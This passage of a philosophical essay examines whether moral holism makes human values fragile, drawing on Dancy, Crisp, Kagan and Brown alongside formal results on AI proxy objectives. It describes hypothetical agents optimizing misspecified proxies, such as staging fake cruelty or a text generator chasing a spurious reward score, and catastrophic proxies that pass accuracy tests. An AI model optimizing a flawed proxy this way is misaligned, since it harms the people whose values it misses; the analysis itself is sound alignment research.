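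Now suppose an agent leaves out science and puts all ten units into art. The resulting future is worth 10, the best possible. An agent that leaves out art also gets 10. Neth's Minimal Balance condition fails here because one of the best outcomes contains no science.

Low floors do no harm under this rule either. In Neth's example with a floor of −10, the agent that ignored *y* reduced the sum of the two dimensions to −5.68. The higher of the two is still 4.32, and no feasible outcome does better.

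The omission is harmless only if the agent can raise either dimension equally well. If a unit of effort raised art by just 0.01, an agent whose proxy left out science would reach 0.1 instead of 10, though leaving out art would then be harmless. With any number of dimensions, at most one omission can reduce the value achieved under this rule, because the agent loses nothing as long as its proxy includes a dimension that can reach the highest level. RUIN requires more than one critical dimension, so it is false for every value function of this kind.

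In this example, neither art nor science ever counts against a future, but Dancy's holism also allows reasons to reverse. To cover that case, suppose someone thinks a town should specialize, and values it by the gap between its levels of music and sport. With music at 6 and sport at 3, the town is worth 3. Another unit of music would raise that to 4, and another unit of sport would lower it to 2. If the levels were swapped, music would count against the town and sport would count in its favour. Yet an agent that leaves out sport puts ten units into music, and the gap is 10, the largest the budget allows. Few people have this taste, but it is coherent, so holism doesn't entail RUIN even if every dimension can reverse. It doesn't entail SHORTFALL either, since the agent reaches the best outcome.

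### Substitutes and complements

Art and science are substitutes in the first example. Perfect complements are the opposite extreme, where value equals the lower of two dimensions. The table compares four rules, each with ten units to divide between two dimensions.

| Value of the outcome | Best possible | After leaving one dimension out |
|---|---|---|
| The higher of the two | 10 | 10 |
| The sum of the two | 10 | 10 |
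| The sum of their square roots | 4.47 | 3.16 |
| The lower of the two | 5 | 0 |

The rules in the first and last rows are holistic in the same way, because under both, raising a dimension sometimes makes no difference. But the omission loses no value under one rule and all of it under the other. We therefore can't infer anything about fragility from the fact that a dimension's worth depends on its context unless we also know the direction of that dependence.

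The formula with the exponent ρ shows the same contrast for ten dimensions. Omitting one dimension is ruinous when ρ is close to 0, but when ρ is above 1, the dimensions are substitutes, and the best plan puts the whole budget into a single dimension. At ρ = 2, this plan gives a U of about 3.16, compared with 1 for an even split. An agent that leaves out any one dimension can do equally well by putting the whole budget into another.

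Human values probably include both substitutes and complements. Two styles of music may be substitutes, while happiness and novelty are complements if Yudkowsky is right about the endless loop. Someone who argues from context-dependence to fragility has to show that the dimensions in question are strong complements.

### A proxy that misses a condition

Holism does bring a different danger, because a proxy can include every dimension and still omit a condition that the worth of one of them depends on.

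The standard example is malicious pleasure. In *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, Zimmerman (2015) imagines that John is pleased at Mary's pain. As an illustration, he gives John's being pleased a value of +5 and his being pleased at Mary's pain a value of −10. He says that malice might mitigate, nullify or invert the goodness of a pleasure. In Dancy's terms, malice would be an attenuator, a disabler or a flipper.

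Zimmerman also reports an observation by the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Noah Lemos that John's pleasure is just as malicious if he mistakenly believes Mary is in pain. So an agent can give the right weight to everyone's pain and still misjudge the value of pleasure.

Suppose an agent counts all pleasure as good and all pain as bad, and has 100 units of resources. It can use each unit either for concerts, which produce 1 unit of innocent pleasure, or for fake cruelty, which produces 1.1 units of malicious pleasure in spectators who believe the victims are really suffering. Nobody is in pain either way. In the table, mitigation means that malicious pleasure keeps a fifth of its worth, and inversion means that each unit of it is worth −2, following Zimmerman's numbers.

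| Outcome | Agent's score | Value if malice mitigates | Value if malice nullifies | Value if malice inverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Concerts only | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Half of each | 105 | 61 | 50 | −60 |
| Staged cruelty only | 110 | 22 | 0 | −220 |

The agent chooses staged cruelty whichever of the three is true. If malice only mitigates the value of pleasure, this choice wastes 78% of the possible value, which an atomist can accept. Missing a condition can therefore lose most of the value even if no reason ever changes valence. But if malice inverts the value of pleasure, the agent makes the world far worse than an empty one by producing more of something it was right to include.

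The result depends on staged cruelty's small advantage in efficiency. If it produced 0.9 units of pleasure instead of 1.1, the agent would choose the concerts, and the same mistake in its values would do no harm. There is still some reason to expect harm, because people's conditions on pleasure may rule out efficient ways of producing it. An agent that misses many conditions has many forbidden methods available, and the mistake does harm if even one of them is more efficient than every permitted method.

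The opposite mistake, counting something good as bad, is usually less serious. McKeever and Ridge mention the view that pain can count in favour of an act when it is part of an athletic achievement. An agent that counted all pain as bad might discourage marathons, and their value would be lost. The loss would stop there because the agent would avoid the cases it misjudges, whereas an agent that counted all pleasure as good would seek out cases of malicious pleasure.

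Philosophers disagree about what the agent gets wrong. A follower of Dancy can say that the spectators' pleasure is itself bad. Zimmerman holds that "John is pleased" is too incomplete a description to have any value, good, bad or neutral, until we know what he is pleased about, so the agent's mistake is to give it a score at all. People who hold either view can agree on how bad the staged cruelty is. But a simple hedonist would say the agent makes no mistake. In the version of hedonism Zimmerman describes, a pleasure's value is its duration multiplied by its intensity, so a pleasure with a duration of 10 and an intensity of 5 is worth 50 whether or not it is about Mary's pain. By that standard, the staged cruelty is the best future available.

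Holism makes this kind of mistake possible but not inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a theory on which to be good is just to be non-malicious pleasure. On this theory, the valence of pleasure depends on whether it is malicious, yet one short principle covers every case. An agent that followed this principle would choose the concerts.

### Small errors that pass a test

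Ordinary experience might not reveal a missing condition. If 2% of people's pleasures are malicious, an agent that counts every pleasure as good will agree with us on 98% of them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with the same structure, in which a text generator can produce three outputs, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Its reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious score. Of the two common outputs, the more acceptable one gets the higher reward, so the reward looks reliable. But the rare output gets the highest reward, mainly because of the spurious score. Strong optimization makes the generator favour it, and average acceptability falls below its original level.

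Cross and colleagues ask how strict a test must be to exclude such proxies. In their model, researchers train an agent, check that its value function is similar enough to the human one, and then let it optimize the world. As before, a proxy is η-catastrophic if every optimizing rule eventually brings expected human value to η or below, and simply catastrophic if η is the lowest value of any outcome.

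Their first test is for a world with finitely many outcomes, each with a score from 0 to 1. A proxy passes if it disagrees with the human function on no more than a share β of the outcomes. If the human function gives no outcome a perfect score of 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass whenever β allows at least one error. The proof uses a proxy that gives the worst outcome a score of 1 and matches the human function on all the others. In the railway example, one wrong score out of four leads to a crash in this way. With ten switches there would be 1,024 combinations, so a proxy could score 99.9% of them correctly and still be catastrophic.

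The second result applies when people regard some outcomes as perfect and use at least three different scores. A catastrophic proxy then needs one more error than there are perfect outcomes. It has to be wrong about every perfect outcome, since otherwise some optimizing rule could select one, and it has to rank the worst outcome first. If people gave a score of 1 to both trains going straight, the railway proxy would need two errors instead of one. If 600 outcomes out of 1,000 were perfect, a catastrophic proxy would need 601. People who regard more outcomes as perfect can therefore tolerate a much less accurate proxy.

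This reassurance is limited, because a proxy counts as η-catastrophic only if every optimizing rule leads to disaster. The informal companion piece, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, interprets this as letting people choose the rule, which favours them. Suppose the railway agent gives both the perfect outcome and the crash a score of 1. Its proxy isn't η-catastrophic for any η, since one rule would always choose the perfect outcome. But if all four outcomes start out equally likely, the Boltzmann rule ends with equal chances of the perfect outcome and the crash.

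In the continuous version of the model, *n* numbers between 0 and 1 describe the world, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Value functions must be continuous and reach both 0 and 1. The researchers sample outcomes, and a proxy passes if the chance that its score is off by more than α is below β. Cross and colleagues prove that for every human value function, and every α and β between 0 and 1, some catastrophic proxy passes.

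The proof uses the thin spike at the worst outcome and a second, downward spike elsewhere, so that the proxy still reaches 0. The spikes can be arbitrarily narrow. If *n* is 1, the sampling is uniform and β is 0.01, a proxy whose two spikes have a combined width of less than 0.01 will pass. If there is only one worst outcome, a test that always checked it would exclude proxies that are catastrophic without qualification. Even then, η-catastrophic proxies would remain for every η above 0.

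Neither version assumes anything about how dimensions combine. The human function can be a sum, a product or a rule under which pleasure sometimes counts against an outcome, so these results don't support the idea that fragility comes from holism. Holism adds a more natural way for the errors to arise. Nobody would write down a thin spike on purpose, but someone might well write down a simple rule like "all pleasure is good", or an agent might learn it.

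### All the right dimensions

The third model covers proxies that omit nothing. Human value depends on a list of attributes, such as happiness or the number of cats, and always rises when one attribute rises and the others stay the same. The agent's function also rises with each attribute, but it may trade them off at different rates. Cross and colleagues call this function a tradeoff proxy. Neth mentions that a simple way to end up with one is to use an unweighted sum because nobody knows the correct weights.

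The result depends on the efficient frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the feasible levels of the attributes are bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some state on the frontier has a human value of η or less. The agent always ends up on the frontier, because it would improve any other state according to its proxy, so human value can't end up below its lowest level on the frontier. It can fall that far, because every state on the frontier maximizes some tradeoff proxy.

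In their restaurant example, the agent has a fixed budget, so buying better ingredients to satisfy its customers means serving fewer meals. Suppose the restaurant can reach any combination in which meals² + satisfaction² is at most 100, and that human value is meals + 3 × satisfaction. The best point on the frontier is worth about 31.6, and the worst, with ten meals and no satisfaction, is worth 10. A tradeoff proxy can therefore lower human value to 10, but no further. An agent that gave meals 100 times the weight of satisfaction would come close, with satisfaction at about 0.1.

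The size of the loss depends on how much people care about satisfaction. If they gave it 30 times the weight of meals instead of 3, the same point would be worth about 3% of the best. In both cases, human value is a plain sum and every attribute always counts in favour. Wrong weights can therefore lose nearly all the value even when no attribute changes valence or interacts with another. This differs from RUIN, which is about leaving a dimension out, but it is close to Carlsmith's version of fragility. According to the companion piece, the two attributes also fall far short of covering what people want from a restaurant, since an agent with only these two might pay to have a wealthier competitor robbed.

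Human value can fall to the lowest level of any feasible state only if the world meets a stricter condition. There must be a feasible state that, compared with each of the others, is better in some attributes and worse in others. If the feasible states form a suitably tilted rhombus, two opposite corners meet this condition. The restaurant doesn't meet it, because serving no meals and satisfying nobody is worse than everything else it could do, and no tradeoff proxy would lead there. At the other extreme are regions that Cross and colleagues call "sturdy", where no tradeoff proxy is η-catastrophic for any η. For example, if one state had the highest level of every attribute, optimizing any tradeoff proxy would lead to it. Cross and colleagues regard both extremes as unnatural.

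### Where the model stops

In the third model, human value always rises with every attribute, so the model leaves out the kinds of context-dependence that matter for holism. It doesn't cover the case of art and science, in which raising the lower dimension makes no difference, or pleasure that becomes bad when it is malicious.

If human value depended only on pleasure and always rose with it, any proxy that also rose with pleasure would rank every outcome correctly, and optimizing it would be safe. In the staged cruelty example, the agent's score also rises with pleasure, but optimizing it leads to the outcome worth −220. The guarantee that human value will stay at or above the lowest point on the frontier depends on fixed valence, so a holist can't rely on it.

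All three sets of results also show only that bad proxies exist. Estimating how likely training is to produce one requires a probability distribution over the value functions an agent might learn. Cross and colleagues consider a simplicity prior, which gives more probability to functions that short computer programs can produce. But program length depends on the programming language, and *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, a follow-up to their work, shows that the choice of language can make the probability of a catastrophic proxy arbitrarily high or low. Suppose every program in a language produces one catastrophic proxy, except for programs that begin with ten zeros, which work normally. A random program then produces that proxy at least 1,023 times out of 1,024. If the other programs produced a harmless proxy instead, catastrophe would be very rare. One reader also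 questioned the choice of a simplicity prior, since a function learned from a huge amount of data might be about as complex as the data.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) comes closer to a claim about likelihood. Its main result indicates that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximizing expected proxy reward, unless an astronomical number of bits go into specifying the proxy. Such an agent would do better to follow an uninformed policy and keep things at their present level. The paper also proves a result called Goldilocks' law: however few bits are available to specify a proxy, some proxy improves on the present if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited.

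Holism could increase the number of bits needed to specify value, because a full specification would have to include the conditions on each feature as well as the features themselves. The increase depends on how many conditions there are, and a single condition such as "non-malicious" adds very little. An atomist who recognizes a million separate dimensions would need a long specification even without such conditions.

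## Checking how the features were divided and removed

The agent that staged cruelty overlooked a condition on the value of pleasure, but an atomist can describe its mistake without mentioning conditions. Suppose every unit of pleasure is worth +1, and every unit of pleasure at someone's supposed pain carries a separate penalty of −3. The spectators' 110 units are then worth 110 − 330 = −220, the same total as when malice inverted the value of pleasure. On this description, the value of pleasure never changes, and the agent has left out a dimension. So whether a case supports holism, and even whether it counts as a case of fragility, can depend on how we divide up the features.

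### Building the condition into the feature

The atomist can lengthen the reason here too, as in the case of the borrowed book, by replacing "pleasure" with "pleasure that isn't malicious", which counts in favour everywhere. Fehige (2005), in *In the balance*, a review of *Ethics Without Principles*, points out that atomists can also keep the short features and count their combination as one more. Suppose someone thinks that pain is bad but that it is good for murderers to suffer. Fehige gives a murder a value of −10, the murderer's pain −2 and the combination +3. A punished murder then comes to −9, better than the −10 of an unpunished one. Dancy would say that the murder makes the pain good, and he could reach the same total by giving the pain a value of +1.

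Fehige thinks examples like this offer some hope of a "translation theorem", which would show that each side can express whatever the other can. The two sides would then have only the question of which description is more natural left to argue about.

Hedden and Muñoz use a similar device to defend the Strong Pareto principle. Suppose a life that scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning seems better than one that scores 100 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, because so much pleasure throws the life out of balance. Hedden and Muñoz suggest treating balance as a third dimension, with a score of, for example, −2 times the gap between the other two scores. The lives then score (50, 50, 0) and (100, 50, −100), which add up to 100 and 50. More pleasure still counts in favour of a life, but here the loss of balance outweighs it.

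This formula oddly makes the endless loop worse than an empty universe. With 100 for happiness and 0 for novelty, the loop gets −200 for balance and a total of −100. Removing all its happiness would raise the total to 0. Hedden and Muñoz mention an objection of this kind, familiar from debates about equality, that reducing one good to match another can't make anything better in any respect. They chose the formula only as an illustration, but an atomist who blames imbalance for the loop's worthlessness has to say that a less happy loop would be better in at least one way.

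Hedden and Muñoz define a dimension as a genuine and distinct respect in which things can be good or bad, to which overall value responds. If too much talent makes someone a worse philosopher, then talent isn't a dimension, though closeness to the ideal amount may be. Anything that changed its valence would not count as a dimension, so atomism about dimensions is true by definition, and Dancy has no reason to deny it.

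### Whether the condition is part of the reason

Crisp's objection that Dancy's examples are of non-ultimate reasons suggests a principled way to choose between descriptions, which is to keep redescribing a feature until we reach something that matters for its own sake. This works well for the borrowed book, but less well for malicious pleasure, because pleasure is one of the most plausible examples of such a thing. An atomist has to say that innocent pleasure, rather than pleasure itself, matters for its own sake.

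*Ethics without reasons?* also contains an argument that doesn't depend on examples. Crisp suggests that justifying an act may be like explaining an event. A full explanation of a forest fire includes the oxygen and the dry wood as well as the match. If a full reason is like that, it includes every condition that Dancy calls an enabler, and nothing outside it could change its valence. Dancy usually replies that a condition can be necessary without counting in favour of anything. That reply fits the fire too, since we don't usually say that the oxygen started it.

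The reply requires us to tell which fact is the reason and which are only enablers. Tsu argues in *Reason Holism, Individuation, and Embeddedness* that we can't separate the two, because a feature counts as a reason only when we take it together with its context. Tsu doesn't offer this as support for atomism, which may fail on the same grounds.

Tsu also notes that Crisp and some other atomists accept that non-moral considerations work holistically. They claim only that considerations expressed in terms of virtues, such as justice or kindness, keep their valence. "Malicious" is a similar term, so the atomist's longer feature may keep its valence partly because it already contains a moral judgement.

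Finding a feature that never changes valence may do little to settle whether holism is true. *Crisp's ‘Ethics Without Reasons?’* (2007), a short reply on the particularists' behalf, agrees with Crisp that Dancy's main formulation of holism conflicts with the existence of invariant reasons, but proposes a better formulation modelled on a treatment of context-sensitivity in the philosophy of language. Even without this change, a weak holist can accept that innocent pleasure always counts in favour of an act while denying that pleasure always does.

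### Whether redescription makes anything simpler

Brown and Fletcher's dispute over whether Dancy's theory has too many values is also about redescription. In reply to *Two Kinds of Holism about Values*, Fletcher argues that simplicity is an advantage only if a theory gets the values right and doesn't bring in the same complexity elsewhere.

Fletcher thinks a theory of fixed values can't be both simpler than Dancy's and consistent with our judgements. If A's pleasure is worth +5 however B feels about him, the theory is simple, but it contradicts our judgement that the pleasure is better when B admires him. Evaluating the pleasure together with B's attitude removes the contradiction, but the theory is then no simpler than Dancy's. A defender of fixed values can reply that we are speaking loosely when we call a pleasure better in one case than in another. Fletcher wants an argument for this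 reply, since such cases provide much of the support for value holism.

If ten circumstances can each be present or absent, there are 1,024 possible contexts. Dancy may have to list 1,024 values for one pleasure, and Moore may have to list 1,024 combinations with one value each. A pattern such as "malice reverses the value of any pleasure" would shorten both lists.

The same is true of reasons. "Pleasure that isn't malicious, undeserved or based on a lie" has as many conditions as a holist's list of the things that stop pleasure from being a reason, so the complexity has only moved into the name of the feature. Redescribing a feature is more useful when the new feature also explains something else.

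### How far redescription can go

In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz gives an example of a useful redescription. Schwarz likes cycling and likes listening to music, but not both at once, because it is then impossible to focus on either. So focus must matter too, which would also explain why a driver turns off the radio while parking. Schwarz draws the general rule that if replacing one component with another improves some outcomes and worsens others, we haven't yet identified all the components.

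The rule can handle a view that philosophers attribute to Kant, on which happiness changes valence, making things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives the four possibilities the values in the table below. Brown reports that the philosopher Graham Oddie replaces happiness with desert, which is present when a virtuous person is happy or a vicious person is unhappy. Each value is then a sum in which virtue always adds 4 and desert always adds 2.

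| Person | Value | Virtue + desert |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 | 4 + 2 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | 4 + 0 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 2 | 0 + 2 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | 0 + 0 |

These judgements are therefore holistic if we describe people by their happiness, and atomistic if we describe them by what they deserve.

Schwarz admits that deriving a sum from the rule requires some technical assumptions. One is that we can match any intermediate value by adjusting a single component. One reader objected that if the happiness of deserving people always matters more than that of undeserving people, the possible values of desert may form two separate ranges, and no adjustment could reach a value between them.

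Oddie's method doesn't work for a value function with two critical dimensions and no negative values. Suppose a future is worth 100 if it contains both happiness and novelty, 1 if it contains only one of them, and 0 if it contains neither. We can describe these four possibilities with two independent yes-or-no features in three ways: happiness and novelty, happiness and whether the two match, or novelty and whether the two match. Under each description, the value of a future can be the sum of separate contributions from the two features only if a particular pair of futures has the same total value as the other pair. But the pair containing the best future is always worth at least 100, while the other pair is worth at most 2.

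Brown thinks that Oddie's restriction to independent features is arbitrary. His own definition of additivity only forbids adding the values of parts that overlap, and it allows parts such as "this future is not a happy loop". Each of our four futures makes three statements of this kind true. Suppose the statements have these values:

- not both happy and novel: −66
- not happiness without novelty: 33
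- not novelty without happiness: 33
- not empty of both: 34

The best future then gets 33 + 33 + 34 = 100, the happy loop gets −66 + 33 + 34 = 1, and the other two futures also get the right totals.

Brown proves that such numbers exist for any assignment of values to a finite set of possibilities. A holist's judgements can therefore be written as a sum of this kind too, so the existence of the sum is no evidence for atomism. The sum doesn't explain anything either, because we worked out the numbers from the totals we wanted. Brown admits that this would look like cheating to someone who thinks the values of the parts explain the value of the whole. As a last resort, Schwarz allows an even easier solution, treating a complete description of everything that matters as the only thing with ultimate value.

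### Boredom as a relation between experiences

Whether an experience is novel depends on which of its similarities to other experiences count. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* points out that we wouldn't want to get bored with breathing or with obeying the same laws of physics every day. But playing the same level of a video game forever is boring, even if the pixels are a slightly different colour each time.

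He proposes that very low-level things, such as breathing, and very high-level things, such as thinking, may repeat, and that we should look for novelty at the levels in between. Roughly, something is novel if we can still gain a new insight from it.

The same history can count as novel or repetitive depending on the level at which it is described. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys a different game each time, until it gains access to its own code and sees the same steps running again and again. Likewise, an agent that valued novelty only at the level of pixels could bring about a future that we would find endlessly repetitive, even though its goals included something called novelty.

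One reader of the essay suggested that we should assign utility to a whole sequence, such as strawberries on Tuesday, blueberries on Wednesday and bananas on Thursday, rather than to eating strawberries. Suppose a fruit is worth 1 the first time someone eats it in a week and 0 after that.

| What we evaluate | Strawberries three times | Three different fruits | Does its worth depend on context? |
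|---|---|---|---|
| Each serving of fruit | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | Yes |
| Each serving of a new fruit | 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | No |
| The whole week | 1 | 3 | No |

The weeks have the same values in every row. In the top row, the second serving of strawberries is worth nothing, though it would have been worth 1 after blueberries, so the case is holistic. The middle row is atomistic because "new" already refers to the other servings, just as "malicious" refers to what a pleasure is about. The bottom row is trivially atomistic because it assigns values to complete histories, which aren't part of anything larger and so can't have different values in different contexts.

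Brown gives a reason to take the top row seriously. He calls a part complete if it could exist on its own. A quarter of a painting is complete, because someone could cut it out and hang it on a wall. Being red isn't complete, because nothing can be red without being a particular shade of red. Brown argues that additivity matters only where some of the parts are complete. He imagines a painting that is good because its two halves contrast, though neither half contains any contrast.

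A single experience is plausibly complete too, since a very short life could consist of nothing else. Novelty in a life is like the contrast in the painting. So someone rejects value atomism about experiences if they think the superb experience is worth a great deal once but a billion replays add almost nothing. Calling the first playing a "new experience" lets us add up the values of experiences again, but it doesn't change what this person thinks a replay is worth.

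The boredom case depends on goods that lose value when repeated, and not all goods do. Fehige observes that painting the same picture every day is problematic in a way that relieving the same amount of suffering by the same means every day is not. An agent with no taste for novelty could relieve suffering this way forever without any loss.

### What a contrast between two cases can prove

Someone making a fragility argument takes one dimension away and asks how much value is left. Moral philosophers use a similar method to find out whether a factor matters. In *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, Kagan (1992) illustrates what a factor is with the example of someone who must row out to save a drowning person. One factor in whether rowing out is right is that it would save a life.

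James Rachels made the best-known use of the method in a 1975 article on euthanasia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts his example of two men who want their young cousins dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones intends to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and doesn't save him. Rachels expects us to agree that Smith behaves no worse than Jones, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

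The comparison requires the two cases to be alike in every other way. Scott Hill denies that they are, because Jones could either kill his cousin or let him die, whereas Smith couldn't merely let him die. The comparison also requires us to judge the pair correctly, and Frances Kamm doubts that we do. She thinks that if killing one of the men would bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones.

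In "The Additive Fallacy" (1988), Shelly Kagan attacks a further step in Rachels's argument. Even if it makes no difference in the bathroom cases whether someone kills or lets die, it may make a difference in other cases. To rule that out, Rachels has to assume that a factor that matters at all makes a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. Kagan thinks this in turn assumes that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of its factors, and he asks why the factors should add rather than, say, multiply. He also points out that someone could find an equally good pair in which killing does seem far worse. If both inferences were valid, killing would be both worse and not worse than letting die.

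The futures worth 100, 1, 1 and 0 show how this can happen. Adding novelty to a happy future raises its value from 1 to 100, and adding it to an unhappy one raises it from 0 to 1. A philosopher who looked at only one of these pairs would say that novelty is worth 99 or 1, depending on the pair, but neither figure is its weight in general.

Brown traces the fallacy to a careless definition of additivity, on which the value of "X and Y" is always the value of X plus the value of Y. This definition counts any overlap between X and Y twice. For example, "X and X" means the same as X, so the value of X would have to equal twice itself, and everything would have a value of zero. Brown suggests that "Naive Additive Fallacy" would be a better name for Kagan's target.

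Fragility doesn't require the further step. RUIN compares the future an agent would bring about if its values lacked one dimension with the best future it could have brought about. It doesn't specify how much that dimension is worth in other comparisons. The two futures don't have to be alike in every other respect, since an agent that ignores novelty will probably produce more happiness than the best future contains.

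Saying that a future is worthless *because* it lacks novelty requires a clean contrast. Anyone who concluded from the loop that novelty is the most important thing to increase in today's world would commit Kagan's fallacy.

A list in *In Praise of Boredom* could lead readers to make this mistake. Yudkowsky calls any such list a fool's errand, but he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness, and says that losing any one of them would remove most of the future's expected value. If that value were a sum of separate contributions from each quality, none of them negative, at most one quality could account for most of it. The list therefore makes sense only if the qualities interact, if losing one would also remove others, or if losing one would make some part of the future worse than nothing.

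### Goods without which nothing is good

One argument in value theory uses indispensability to defend monism, the view that only one kind of thing is good in itself, against pluralism, the view that several kinds are. If, for example, nothing is good without consciousness, then everything else is worth nothing when consciousness is absent. According to this argument, it follows that everything else is worth nothing in itself, so consciousness is the only thing that is good in itself.

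The conclusion depends on the assumption that Kagan criticizes, that a feature makes the same contribution everywhere. Without that assumption, discovery could add nothing to a universe without consciousness and still add value elsewhere. Pluralists can say that discovery is good when someone is there to appreciate it, but that the absence of consciousness defeats its value. A follower of Moore can even say that discovery keeps its value in an unconscious universe, but that the whole is worthless because of how the parts combine.

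If two goods are indispensable, the argument leads to a contradiction. If value is the product discovery × experience, anything that lacks either one has no value, so the argument would show that each is the only good. Since RUIN implies that more than one dimension is critical, anyone who accepts it in this strict form has to reject the argument.

Showing that pleasure is indispensable wouldn't help a hedonist either. As Pummer (2017) notes, most pluralists already accept that pleasure is good for people in itself. They disagree with hedonists about whether anything else is.

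### Everything except boredom

RUIN makes sense only if there is such a thing as "the rest" of human value. If value is a sum, we can delete the term for novelty and keep the others. With other ways of combining values, we can hold novelty at some fixed level and let the agent optimize what remains. If value is a product of positive amounts, the agent ranks outcomes the same way whatever that level is.

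When a feature is removed from an agent's goals by holding it fixed, the level at which it is held sometimes determines how bad the outcome is, even among agents that all care about "everything except novelty". Let value be happiness × novelty + knowledge, with ten units of effort to divide among the three. The best plan puts five units each into happiness and novelty, for a value of 25. If the agent's goals hold novelty at 5, its score is 5 × happiness + knowledge, so it puts everything into happiness and the true value is 0. If they hold novelty at 0.5, its score is 0.5 × happiness + knowledge, so it puts everything into knowledge and the true value is 10, or 40% of the best.

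Changes of valence can make the ambiguity worse. Take the rule happiness × (novelty − 1), again with ten units of effort. If we hold novelty at 5, the agent maximizes happiness and the true value is −10. If we hold it at 0, the agent avoids happiness and the true value is 0. The best possible value is 20.25, so both agents do terribly, though they want opposite things. RUIN is still coherent, because each agent has definite goals, but someone who rejects a simple rule for combining dimensions has to say which agent they mean.

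Values can also depend on one another for their content. Nobody can discover the same thing twice without forgetting it in between, so a mind that valued discovery itself couldn't satisfy that value by replaying one discovery forever. If it cared about discovery enough, it would keep looking for new things to learn, even without boredom. So the mind in Yudkowsky's example must care little about discovery, or care only about the feeling of it. It probably also lacks other values that relate one experience to another, such as learning and personal growth.

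We can describe this mind without contradiction as scoring each experience separately and adding up the scores. Whether it lacks one dimension or several depends on whether we count relations between experiences as one dimension. The count matters for RUIN, which is about leaving out one dimension at a time, but it doesn't change what the agent does or how good the resulting future is.

An artificial agent's goals could lack novelty from the start, but removing boredom from a human might change their other values too. Yudkowsky says in *In Praise of Boredom* that nobody knows how our values would shift if we lost a single emotion. People who could no longer feel bored might slowly stop caring about their work, or might come to want different things from their friends. That is a reason not to treat the looping mind as a human mind with one part removed.

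Talk of dimensions is atomistic only about how we represent values, since it assumes that we can write a value function with separate entries for happiness, novelty and the rest. Happiness × novelty has separate entries just as happiness + novelty does, although in the product the contribution of each depends on the other. Dancy rejects atomism about what things contribute, which is a further claim. A programmer can delete one line of a program without assuming that each line contributes a fixed share of what the program does, and the deletion may stop the whole program from running.

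## What the answer changes for writing down or teaching values

The agent that creates an endless loop and the agent that stages cruelty need different repairs. The first agent's list of goals lacks novelty, so its designers can fix it by adding novelty. The second agent's list already includes pleasure and pain. Suppose its designers add beauty, knowledge and friendship, and concerts and staged cruelty produce equal amounts of all three. Both options gain the same number of points, and the agent still prefers staged cruelty because it produces slightly more pleasure. To change that, the designers need an entry that mentions malice, either as a condition on the value of pleasure or as a separate penalty.

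A complete list can still fail if its items have the wrong weights, as in the restaurant case. So someone who knows only that value is fragile doesn't yet know what to fix.

### A rule that states its own exception

Designers can add a condition only if somebody can state it. Holism allows this, since reasons can change valence in a regular way. McKeever and Ridge give an example in *Principled Ethics* (2006), quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book. In their sample moral theory, the fact that an act would promote pleasure is a reason to do it if and only if the pleasure is nonsadistic. The fact that an act would promote pain is always a reason against it. An act is right if no alternative has a greater balance of reason-giving pleasure over pain. McKeever and Ridge don't endorse this theory, but it shows that a holistic theory can be stated in three sentences.

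The reviewer replies that an atomist could rewrite the theory with "nonsadistic pleasure" as the reason, and finds it hard to see how anyone could choose between the two versions. Someone writing an agent's goals doesn't have to choose, because both versions lead to the same instruction to count a pleasure unless it is sadistic.

The reviewer suggests that particularists might do better with a more demanding holism, on which there is no limit to the number of features that could be reasons or enablers. Nobody could then finish writing down the theory in either version. This kind of holism should worry a designer, but McKeever and Ridge argue against it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, they argue that a person with practical wisdom can reliably tell what is right in a full range of new situations. They think this would be impossible unless a finite number of features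 could be reasons, and a finite number of enablers and defeaters affected them in regular ways.

Some critics reply that this exaggerates what wise people can do, and that moral skill may fail in completely new situations. If they are right, designers have less guidance, because a powerful optimizer is likely to create situations that nobody has faced before.

McKeever and Ridge also describe principles with a built-in hedge. In one example, the fact that an act would be pleasant is a reason to do it unless another feature of the situation explains why it isn't. A person can use this principle because they would notice if the pleasure came from cruelty. An agent that didn't see why cruelty mattered wouldn't apply the exception, so its designers would still have to describe cruelty.

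### Dancy's guarantee

In his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy describes defending a principle by adding exceptions to it. Suppose we claim that a promise is always a reason to do what one promised. Someone objects that the promised act might be immoral, so we add the condition that it is not immoral. Someone else objects that the promise might have been made under threat, so we add the condition that it was not. Dancy sees no obvious point at which this has to stop.

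Dancy thinks that a description with no exceptions, even if we reached one, would no longer describe the reason. It would guarantee only that there was a reason somewhere in it, and he doesn't see why reasons should need guarantees. He may be right about reasons, but a designer wants that guarantee, because an agent with a complete description would keep the right promises even if it had the wrong theory of why they mattered. The designer's problem is that the exceptions may never end.

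Dancy argues that instructions that name virtues, such as "be considerate", have exceptions too. It may be considerate to wipe a torturer's brow, he says, but that hardly gives anyone a reason to do it. A defender of the instruction could answer that helping a torturer isn't truly considerate. But then the agent has to know when an act is truly considerate, which is much of what it was supposed to learn from the instruction.

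Dancy doesn't think people need such instructions. He compares moral competence to knowing the word "and". A competent speaker understands "two and two make four", "the smoke rose higher and higher" and "And what do you think you are doing?" without deriving all three from a core meaning. Similarly, someone with moral experience knows many of the ways cruelty can matter. They have learned from earlier cases what to look for in a new one, but they still have to examine the new case itself.

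### Berker's objection to particularism

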